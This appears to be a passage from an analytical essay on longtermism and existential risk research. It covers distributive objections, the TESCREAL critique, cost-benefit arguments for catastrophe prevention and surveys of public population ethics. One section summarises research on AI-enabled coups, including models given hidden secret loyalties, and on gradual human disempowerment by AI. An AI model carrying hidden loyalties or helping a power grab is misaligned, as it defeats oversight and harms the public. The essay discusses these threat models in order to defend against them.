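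The complaint about distribution concerns the total utilitarian's arithmetic, because a sum of well-being is the same however its parts are arranged.

Suppose that two policies would cut the risk of extinction from extreme warming by the same amount. In the first, rich countries pay for a faster end to fossil fuels. In the second, governments spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which Kemp warns could change rainfall and patterns of disease. Assume that the damage falls entirely on poor farming countries. Suppose also that there are a billion poor people with a well-being of 20 each and a billion rich people with a well-being of 80 each, and that each policy lowers the well-being of everyone in the affected group by 5 units. Because these units measure well-being, not money, they already account for a dollar mattering more to a poor person.

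| | Each poor person | Each rich person | Total (billions) | Sum of square roots (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 20 | 80 | 100 | 13.42 |
| Rich countries pay | 20 | 75 | 95 | 13.13 |
| Poor countries bear the damage | 15 | 80 | 95 | 12.82 |

The total is 95 in both cases and the reduction in risk is equal, so a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer either policy. The last column shows one way to account for distribution. Prioritarians hold that a unit of well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and taking the square root before adding has that effect. On this measure, the second policy does about twice as much harm as the first (a loss of 0.60 against 0.28).

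The two rankings can also conflict outright. If the spraying took 4 units from each poor person instead of 5, its total would rise to 96 and the total utilitarian would choose it, but the prioritarian would still want the rich to pay.

Neither ranking accounts for who caused the warming, which the table does not record. If poor countries had burned most of the coal, every number would be the same, yet many people would think differently about who should pay. The principle that polluters should bear the cost therefore has to come from outside the calculation.

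The prioritarian's protection for the poor is also weaker than it looks once the future enters the calculation. Take the low-end estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people again and give each a well-being of 50. Suppose the original spraying policy, at 5 units each, cut the chance of extinction by an extra five in a billion. This would add

10<sup>16</sup> × 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> × √50 ≈ 0.35 billion

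to its prioritarian score, more than the 0.32 billion by which it had been behind. An advantage in safety far too small to measure would justify moving the whole burden onto the poor. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a different sort of rule, such as a right not to bear the costs of other people's safety without consent or compensation.

Some longtermists have drawn conclusions about rich and poor people directly from total value. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more, which gives them a larger effect on the future. Other things are seldom equal, since saving a life costs far less in a poor country. Many effective altruists donate there.

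The defenders can easily answer the objection when two policies are equally good, because a total utilitarian loses nothing by choosing the fairer one. They can also recommend spraying and compensation together. The objection is serious when the unfair policy is slightly safer or cheaper, and a researcher who reports only the change in extinction risk will not notice that there is a choice to make.

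### The TESCREAL critique

If the field does neglect power and distribution, it may be because this suits influential people. Émile Torres, who spent years in the longtermist movement before becoming one of its fiercest critics, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, make this argument. They coined "TESCREAL" to cover transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an organised transhumanist movement of the early 1990s, and modern cosmism adds the hope of settling space and re-engineering the universe. Singularitarians expect an AI that rapidly improves itself. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better.

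Gebru and Torres published their main paper in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it as an attempt to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do practically any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They find the same people in several of the seven movements and argue that eugenicist attitudes, such as an obsession with IQ, persist in them. They describe AGI as the movements' route to both utopia and apocalypse, and list billionaires who have supported them. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues on its own page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies to centralise power and avoid accountability.

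In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres, Gebru explained why the ideology might appeal to the rich. She argued that it lets billionaires believe that humanity needs their money and intelligence, and that racial discrimination in one of their factories is a small matter by comparison. She added that it does not require them to give up their wealth for the sake of people alive now. She also mentioned the Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text so that ChatGPT would not produce it, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. Whether concern about extinction draws attention away from such harms is a separate, empirical question.

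The field's roots in eugenics are very weak evidence about whether its conclusions are true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which remains valid. Shared offices, conferences and friends are equally weak evidence, because an argument that a pandemic could cause human extinction is good or bad regardless of its author's social ties.

History can still help explain why people adopted a conclusion, which sometimes matters. Most readers cannot check an estimate of the danger from AI for themselves, so they rely partly on the fact that clever people believe it. If those people believe it because it flatters them or makes them rich, their agreement is weaker evidence. A reader who learns this should trust the experts less and look harder at their reasons, which may still be good.

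A belief can serve someone's interests without those interests explaining why they hold it. If interests did explain the belief, it should be rare among people who gain nothing from it, and its supporters should avoid conclusions that would cost them money. Neither expectation holds up very well here. Gebru herself says that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not belong to the movement, and Torres remembers how hard it was to interest them in superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio now both warn of it. Gebru attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with the physicist Max Tegmark, but Bengio may have heard a good argument in that conversation.

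The movement's members also disagree about building AI. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, points out that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, which would ruin the companies that the ideology is supposed to serve, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions which outsiders may miss, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share assumptions about elections and free speech but have different programmes. Brennan objects that Torres infers what everyone in a debate believes from the debate's premises. Many effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism.

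Gebru and Torres reply that utopia and apocalypse are versions of the same story, since in both a small group must take charge of a godlike machine. This fits a company that warns about AGI while building it. It also fits Musk fairly well, since he signed a public call for a pause in 2023 and launched an AI company the same year. But it doesn't fit a person who wants nobody to build the machine. If support for AGI and opposition to it both count as evidence for their theory, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

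The charge that discriminatory attitudes are pervasive also needs better evidence. According to Jaiswal, the paper quotes objectionable statements by leading figures and notes support for Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. This is a good reason to criticise those figures, but finding out how common the attitudes are among thousands of members would require surveying them or studying a representative sample of their writing.

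The historical claim about the companies is stronger than these other arguments. In *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry, Torres argues that the race to build AGI emerged from the movement. When DeepMind and OpenAI began, AGI was a fringe ambition with no obvious profit in it, and some of their founders and early backers had ties to the movement. Ideology may well explain why anyone started. Once the products began to sell, ordinary competition was enough to keep the race going, and it attracted companies that had a profit motive and did not need the ideology.

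### The field's own research on power

Defenders of the field can answer that it has studied concentrated power from early on. The work of two critics, Kemp and Hobson, supports this answer because both come from the Cambridge centre. But people much closer to the founding approach have also written about concentrated power.

The economist Bryan Caplan contributed a chapter on totalitarianism to Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 collection. He argued that past totalitarian regimes had not lasted because they had two weaknesses. When a dictator died, a less committed successor could relax the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Rulers and subjects could also see from freer, richer countries that life could be better. Technology might remove the first weakness by extending a dictator's life, or by letting the regime screen people for docility. A world government would remove the second, because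 there would be no other countries to compare it with. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not decline, and at 25 per cent if only one remained. These are only his guesses, but they show that he thought the risk depended heavily on whether political power stayed divided.

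In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly describes "desired" dystopias that people choose by mistake, dystopias that a small group enforces on everyone else, and dystopias that nobody wants but no one can escape, because competition forces each person or state to act in ways that make all of them worse off.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose their influence even if nobody intended it and no AI system ever rebelled. Governments and companies have had to serve people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over the work, a government can live on taxes from automated firms, much as some oil states live on oil, and has less reason to listen to its citizens. People may keep the legal right to vote but lose the economic leverage that helped make governments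 respond to them. Firms that no longer depend on people can also use their wealth to influence laws and culture, so the effects reinforce one another.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), examines how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse, and the paper describes three ways in which AI could change this. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while governments and armies came to depend on them. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, attack computer networks or design weapons. The paper recommends that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups, that outsiders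 inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the strongest capabilities.

The heads of AI companies have begun to discuss the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, included AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power. He called this awkward to say in his position, and noted that these companies control data centres and advanced models and influence huge numbers of users every day.

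### Future tyrants and present companies

The critics reply that someone can spend a career studying future tyrants and never examine the donors and companies that have power today. This fairly describes Caplan's chapter, in which the danger comes from governments and private wealth plays almost no part. It also fairly describes Ord's account of enforced dystopia. Ord discusses what a regime could do once it was in control, but says little about who is acquiring that control now.

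The rejoinder does not hold against *AI-Enabled Coups*, which includes executives of existing AI companies among the possible plotters and makes recommendations about how those companies train and share their models now. Amodei's essay also names the companies, but a chief executive's warning about his own industry is no substitute for an investigation by someone outside it.

A narrower version of the rejoinder still holds. A coup is an illegitimate seizure of power, so a study of coups will not cover power that companies acquire lawfully, through contracts, lobbying or a dominant share of the market. The AI Now Institute is worried about this kind of power, and believes it is already concentrated in large technology companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* covers lawful, gradual change, but it is mainly about how humans as a whole could lose influence to AI systems. People have very unequal amounts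 of influence to lose, so Hobson and Corry's complaint about the word "humanity" applies here too. None of these works is about the field's own donors.

The proposed remedies have a similar limit. If several American companies and public agencies shared access to the most capable systems, no single one could easily take over the United States, and people elsewhere would also be safer. But the Kenyan workers who filtered text for ChatGPT, for example, would still have no say in what those companies and agencies did.

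## The case for the field's priorities

A defender of existential risk research can base her case on the eight billion people now alive rather than on 10<sup>58</sup> simulated lives. Any of those eight billion might die in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and she can argue that governments could make such disasters less likely at a price their citizens would gladly pay. If she is right, even people who reject transhumanism and total utilitarianism should want much of what the field recommends.

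### Reasons to prevent extinction

Ord devotes a chapter of *The Precipice* to why an existential catastrophe would be bad, and several of his reasons don't depend on the number of future lives. The simplest is that such a catastrophe could kill almost everybody alive today. Anyone who thinks that governments should protect people from war and famine already has a reason to prevent that. But this reason makes the death of all eight billion people only slightly worse than the death of 99 per cent of them, so it supports work on large catastrophes in general and gives extinction little special priority.

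Ord's appeal to the past does single out extinction. He draws on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Each generation inherits languages, sciences and unfinished projects from people it can't give anything back to, so it meets its obligation by passing them on. After extinction, nobody would be left to receive them. People with conservative instincts may find this argument more persuasive than one based on total well-being. It also fits poorly with transhumanism, since someone who wants to hand on a way of life has no obvious reason to want digital descendants.

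Ord also suggests that a civilisation, like a person, can have virtues and vices. A teenager who risks his life for an evening's fun is imprudent, and so is a civilisation that risks its whole future for a few decades' advantage.

*Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* counts these arguments among the achievements of Ord's book, because they let people with a range of ethical views endorse longtermism. They give less support to strong longtermism, because a duty to one's ancestors is one duty among many and need not outweigh a duty to the sick.

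The argument from the number of future people can also be made without a techno-utopian vision. In a debate about Cremer and Kemp's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one commenter imagined a person who wants eight billion unmodified human beings to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives future people 1 per cent of the weight of people today. The commenter thought this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

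If each life lasts 80 years, that future contains 1,250 generations, or 10<sup>13</sup> people. Weighted at 1 per cent, they count as much as 100 billion people today, about twelve times the present population, so this person has a very strong reason to prevent extinction. But in the earlier choice between a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction and vaccines certain to save a million people, he will value the cut at about 108,000 lives and, unlike a total utilitarian, choose the vaccines.

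### A calculation without future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, try to justify more spending on prevention by counting only benefits that governments already count. The 2024 working paper lists Thornley at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field.

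They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord they take a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent.

If this risk is spread evenly over the century, it is about 1.85 per cent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

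Their programme for the United States includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, an observatory to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, measures to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They put the cost at about $320 billion over ten years and round it up to $400 billion. They assume the programme would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To price this benefit they use the "value of a statistical life", which American agencies derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a range that starts at about $7 million. Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later, at rates of up to 7 per cent a year. With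 the least favourable of these inputs, the calculation has four steps:

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so a cut of 0.1 points in its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent reduces it to $646 billion.

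The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough by itself to justify the programme.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cut in risk, which has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. The benefit is proportional to the cut, so other assumptions are easy to try. In this table, the cautious inputs are those used above, and the central inputs are $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

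| Cut in the decade's risk (percentage points) | Share of the 1.85 per cent removed | Benefit, cautious inputs | Benefit, central inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | $65 billion | $161 billion |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | $323 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | 27% | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |

With the cautious inputs, the $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, which is a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. With the central inputs, a 1 in 4,000 chance is enough. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the programme does not break even with either set of inputs. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is a cut of 0.5 points. That is a lot to expect of any ten-year programme, since it would remove more than a quarter of the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

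Ord's probabilities do not appear in the four steps, but they limit how large the cut in risk can be. A reader who thinks the decade's risk is only 0.05 per cent would reject the programme on the cautious inputs even if it worked perfectly. Ord's figures are also not quite estimates of mass death, since his 10 per cent for AI includes dystopias that people survive. His figure for nuclear war counts only if such a war would kill five billion people, most of them through famine, and scientists disagree about how severely it would affect the climate.

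The case for the pandemic measures is sturdier, because it can do without catastrophes on this scale. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1 per cent. Reducing it to 0.8 per cent would be worth

0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion

a year, and the pandemic measures would cost less than that. The reduction is still an assumption, and one pandemic a century is a small sample, but at least the danger has a track record. Biological defences also make up about 94 per cent of the itemised cost.

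The argument from COVID-19 does not support spending on AI, which Ord considers the largest danger. The best defence of that spending is that it is cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which, on the cautious inputs, would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

All these calculations count only American lives. Shulman and Thornley treat protecting foreigners as a further reason to act, and suggest that countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for one country alone. But people in poor countries can pay less to avoid a risk, so the same method would put a lower monetary value on their lives. Hobson and Corry could still ask whose security these calculations measure.

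### What governments may ask of their citizens

Shulman and Thornley also use cost-benefit analysis to limit what governments should do. They contrast it with a "strong longtermist policy", which would treat the absence of future generations as a moral loss that outweighs nearly everything else. A government with this view might pay scientists large salaries to abandon research with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. It might build underground colonies whose residents lived permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and art.

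Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it, because most citizens would withdraw their support. Besides this claim about feasibility, they think that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

Shulman and Thornley argue that this restraint would leave the future only slightly worse off, because the best measures against extinction are also good value for people alive now, and each further measure achieves less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first probability and a monitoring system would halve the second. Either measure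 alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other then removes only a quarter of a point. Measures can therefore overlap, but whether they overlap so much that the expensive ones hardly matter is an empirical question, which Shulman and Thornley answer by judgement.

Refuges are an exception. A bunker would save few of the people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but its occupants might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges out of citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. In their view, longtermists may try to persuade citizens to offer more, but should not lobby governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

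Shulman and Thornley concede a good deal to the democratic critics. They accept that a moral premise should not direct public spending far beyond what citizens will support, and they understand why people might fear longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power". Some of the field's defenders thus support an argument that Cremer and Kemp needed but did not state, that a moral view should not gain influence merely because it claims that more is at stake.

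But the concession has limits. Economists usually infer willingness to pay from wages, purchases and surveys, so citizens need not deliberate together or vote on which dangers to accept. The restriction also does not apply to a foundation that spends its own money or a company that builds an AI system. Cost-benefit analysis is a poor definition of democracy too, since elected governments often pass safety rules that cost more than economists would advise, and voters could reasonably decide to spend extra on preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley's objection is strongest against heavy sacrifices that the public does not accept.

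### Popularity, truth and authority

Some defenders object to the demand for representative values. In the forum discussion of Cremer and Kemp's paper, one commenter argued that majority opinion has been an extremely poor guide to morality, because most people once held abhorrent views about slavery, women and animals. They asked whether Benjamin Lay, an early campaigner against slavery, or the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet because they were outnumbered.

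Cremer and Kemp had already granted that a view's popularity does not settle whether it is right, so this refutes a cruder position than theirs. But the commenter also claimed that being in a minority is only very weak evidence of error, which challenges them. Other participants replied that people remember the minorities who turned out to be right and don't keep track of the small groups whose strange moral convictions came to nothing. Most such convictions must have been wrong, if only because they contradicted one another. A member of a small, unusual group should therefore find out how similar groups went wrong and check for the same faults.

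It also matters whether the majority has rejected a view or never considered it. Lay's contemporaries knew about slavery and many of them defended it. Most people today have probably never thought about the moral weight of people who might live in a million years, so their failure to endorse longtermism is weaker evidence against it than a considered rejection would be.

Even if the longtermists are right, that alone would not entitle them to impose risks on everyone else. A doctor may know that an operation is in her patient's interest and still need the patient's consent. Lay, Bentham and Mill are good precedents for trying to change people's minds, which Cremer and Kemp do not oppose, but not for making dangerous choices on behalf of people who remain unconvinced.

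The doctor's patient mainly risks his own life, though, whereas public decisions usually put other people at risk too. A slaveholder had no right to veto abolition, because he was violating the rights of others. Inaction also imposes risks. A majority that votes against pandemic defences puts at risk the minority who wanted them and future people, who have no vote. A company that builds a dangerous technology puts at risk people who never agreed to it. Anyone who creates or tolerates a serious risk to others therefore needs the authority to do so, and this requirement gives nobody an automatic right to the status quo.

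### Replies to *Democratising Risk*

A forum commenter called Rubi raised more detailed objections. Rubi thought that Cremer and Kemp had taken on too much at once, and that they often claimed there was a case against the techno-utopian approach, with a citation or two, but did not make it. Rubi would have preferred a paper on just one of the topics. Cremer answered that the problems were connected and that a narrower paper would not have been a critique of the approach. She suggested reading the paper as something like a research agenda that lists open questions without settling them.

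This is a fair defence of the paper's breadth, but it weakens the paper's conclusions. A list of unanswered questions can show that a field should do more work, but each claim that a current answer is wrong or dangerous needs its own argument. Cremer said that the paper highlighted assumptions that might be incorrect and did not argue against the approach. Rubi made a similar point in response, saying that pointing out incorrect assumptions is a way of arguing against something.

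Rubi's other main complaint was that the paper passed over obvious counterarguments, including the case for differential technological development and the difficulty of including future generations in democratic decisions. Cremer replied that nobody expects other papers in the field to answer every hypothetical objection. Rubi had asked only for the most obvious ones. Other commenters supplied several that deserved an answer:

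- **Expected value.** Cremer and Kemp criticised the field's reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. A commenter replied that techno-utopian authors, Bostrom among them, had identified this problem and done much of the work on it, and that the alternatives have faults too. A rule to ignore very small probabilities would tell most Americans not to vote, for example. Another participant was willing to accept that result.
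- **Life without industry.** The paper questioned why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industrialisation abhorrent. One commenter associated such a future with a rate of infant and child mortality of nearly 49 per cent. One does not have to be a transhumanist to find that abhorrent, and the paper did not say how such a society would avoid it.
- **Stopping technologies.** Cremer and Kemp had offered a treaty on weather control as evidence that states can restrain a technology. A commenter pointed out that the study they cited also described serious technical obstacles, so the treaty may not deserve the credit. The commercial incentives to develop AI and biotechnology are also much stronger.
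- **Democracy and war.** The paper claimed that democracies make war less likely. The same commenter answered that the research it cited shows only that democracies seldom fight each other. On whether they fight less overall, a review by the political scientist Greg Cashman found mixed results and a link that was weak at best.
- **Violations of rights.** Halstead, an independent researcher with an Oxford doctorate in political philosophy, replied to the charge that longtermism could lead people to violate rights. He said that the same was true of any view that sets priorities, since someone who cared enough about factory farming could use it to excuse terrorism. Another participant thought the danger was greater for longtermists, because the numbers they attach to the future are so much larger.

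The objection about war is probably the most damaging of these, because it concerns a factual claim in Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy. The objection about rights is less damaging, because even if every moral view carries this danger, it can be greater for some views than for others. Shulman and Thornley's account of a strong longtermist policy suggests that the danger here is considerable.

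Several commenters could not tell what the critics wanted instead. One asked whether they would replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, with a citizens' assembly, or have philanthropists hand their money to the state. Another wondered what it would mean to democratise research, and which kinds of diversity the field most needed. Cremer replied that the paper had never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that democracy included more than occasional elections. The authors also said that people should of course work on existential risk, that they were longtermists themselves, and that anyone should be free to pursue the techno-utopian approach.

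These answers rule out the more extreme readings but leave the proposal itself vague. Cremer and Kemp could identify a fault without having a remedy, but they do recommend making decisions about risk more democratic. The merits of that remedy depend on who would decide what, and on whose advice.

The commenters most opposed to the critique disputed both its evidence and that remedy. One argued that democracy suits conflicts over dividing a fixed amount, but that everyone shares an interest in avoiding extinction, so institutions should give more weight to the best thinkers. This argument assumes that people agree on which futures are worth protecting and who should bear the burden of protecting them, and the critics deny that they do.

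Other commenters accepted part of the critique but defended the field's main priorities. The one who doubted the claim about war agreed that researchers should separate extinction from other existential risks. The one who imagined 100,000 years of ordinary human life now put less weight on the idea that technological development is inevitable, and wanted more research on how to influence it. A third wanted the field to concentrate on "ethically robust" priorities, meaning ones plausible on many worldviews, and believed that AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change already qualified. This commenter also called for surveys of how people around the world see existential risks and what they think should be done, because researchers cannot establish on their own that people with other values share their priorities.

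## Whether the public shares the field's values

Psychologists have already run some of the surveys this commenter wanted. Cremer and Kemp claim that few people share the field's moral premises, such as the view that potential future lives matter as much as existing ones. Even if they are right, many people may still share the field's conclusion that governments should do more to prevent extinction. Someone who has never thought about digital minds, for example, may want pandemic defences as much as Bostrom does.

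### The figures the critics used

Cremer and Kemp had little direct evidence in 2021. They cited the 23.6 per cent of philosophers who identified with consequentialism and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which drew 760 responses. Ninety per cent of respondents to the survey were male, and the median age was in the early thirties.

Total utilitarians are consequentialists, so at most 23.6 per cent of the philosophers surveyed could have been total utilitarians. Other people may be more or less utilitarian than philosophers. Consequentialism is also a theory about which actions are right, whereas much of this dispute is about which outcomes are good. Someone who rejects consequentialism because they think it wrong to kill one person to save five can still believe that a world with more happy people in it is better.

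The transhumanist survey covers only people who joined an association, so it tells us little about how common their views are among people who didn't. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people outside the movement would accept its premises, and they call for more surveys. They still judge the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism to be "likely a rare view". That is a reasonable guess, but these two figures do little to support it.

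### Extinction compared with near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes. He himself thought the difference between the last two was greater, because only extinction takes away humanity's whole future.

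Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, presented a version of Parfit's thought experiment to members of the public. The three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. Parfit had used 99 per cent for the intermediate outcome, and the researchers lowered it to make recovery more plausible. Going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent adds four times as many deaths as going from 80 to 100 per cent, so anyone who considers the second step worse must care about something besides the number killed. The researchers describe such a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

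They recruited 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and assigned each at random to one of five versions:

- **Plain:** the three outcomes with no further comment.
- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills zebras instead of people.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophe leaves people unable to have children but kills nobody.
- **Reminder:** a note asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction.
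- **Utopia:** as long as anyone survives, humanity eventually enjoys a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way".

They also gave the plain and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Most participants in every group ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The table shows the share of those participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

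| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Cremer and Kemp cited this study because it found that the public's intuitions overlap with the field's arguments in some contexts. The top row supports their own case better than the figures on philosophers and transhumanists do. About a fifth of the public made the judgement that sets extinction apart from other disasters, compared with 86 per cent of the people committed to preventing it. The second group had only 28 people, all volunteers, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

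The other rows show how easily the answers change. Schubert and colleagues think that people who read the plain version focus on the victims and neglect what comes afterwards. That would explain why more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras. Sterilisation had a similar effect in Britain, but not a statistically significant one in the United States. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that more careful reflection might bring the public closer to the field's view.

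The response to the reminder is weak evidence for this, because the reminder told participants what to think about and some may have just gone along with it. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about three fifths of the Americans found the first difference greater.

In the utopia version, the researchers told participants to assume that the future would be wonderful. Large majorities then said that losing this future would be the worst part of extinction, but they may not believe that such a future is coming. In a separate study of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.

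The utopia version also stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the plain version did not mention. A participant moved by that sentence may be closer to Ord's argument from Burke than to total utilitarianism. In the utopia, humanity returns to its original size and lives without war, crime or sadness, but there are no digital minds or settlement of space. Agreeing with this vision is somewhat different from agreeing with Bostrom's vision of technological maturity.

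### Adding happy people

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that their American participants did not share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. If most people did share it, the critics would have strong evidence that total utilitarianism is alien to the public. The researchers asked 157 people to imagine a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and then to judge the addition of one extremely happy person. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no difference, the average answer was 5.06. The average for adding an extremely unhappy person was 3.08, so participants thought adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad.

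A second study, with 369 people, varied the size of the existing population. Adding the happy person scored 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion neutral people. This pattern fits neither of the simple theories. On a happiness scale that runs to 100, the newcomer raises the total by 100 in both worlds, so a total utilitarian should value the two additions equally. Someone who cares only about average happiness should see almost no benefit in the full world, where the average rises by about

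100 ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>

of a point. The participants valued the newcomer less in the full world, but still clearly thought the world had improved.

Participants stopped preferring larger populations at a surprisingly small size. The researchers asked 402 people to choose between two civilisations that would each last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other, with equally happy inhabitants. A total utilitarian would always choose the larger. Participants preferred ten thousand people to one thousand, and leaned towards ten million over one million. But they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, and their median ideal population was 1.5 million.

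The instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages, though some participants worried about crowding anyway. Participants could also assume that other human populations existed elsewhere, so they may not have been choosing a size for all of humanity. Still, people who don't prefer ten billion happy lives to one billion are unlikely to be swayed by an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> lives.

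Participants also gave suffering more weight than happiness when they judged a whole population. When both were mild and equally intense, the average participant thought about 62 per cent of people had to be happy for the world to be worth having. The most common answer was 51 per cent, as a total utilitarian would say. When the happiness resembled falling in love and the suffering resembled torture, the average rose to about 76 per cent.

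The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a more extreme result, in which people wanted roughly a hundred happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. This reading suits the centre, which argues for giving priority to preventing suffering. A few very large answers can also raise an average. If the result holds, though, many people would want much stronger assurances than total utilitarians would before humanity filled other planets.

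Caviola and colleagues also found that participants more strongly favoured the population with the better total when prompted to reflect. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and most had probably never considered such questions. David Reinstein summarised two expert reviews of the work for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. He called it a strong start that needed follow-up before anyone could be confident about what people in general think.

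### Concern for future generations

Longtermism, at least in a mild form, is not a fringe belief. In *The case for longtermism*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) classed about a quarter of their participants as endorsing it, across four studies with 4,451 people. That share depends on where researchers draw the line on an attitude scale, and agreeing with statements on a questionnaire is much easier than acting on them. In another 2024 paper, Syropoulos, Law and Young wrote that few people donate, volunteer or change careers for the sake of the long-term future.

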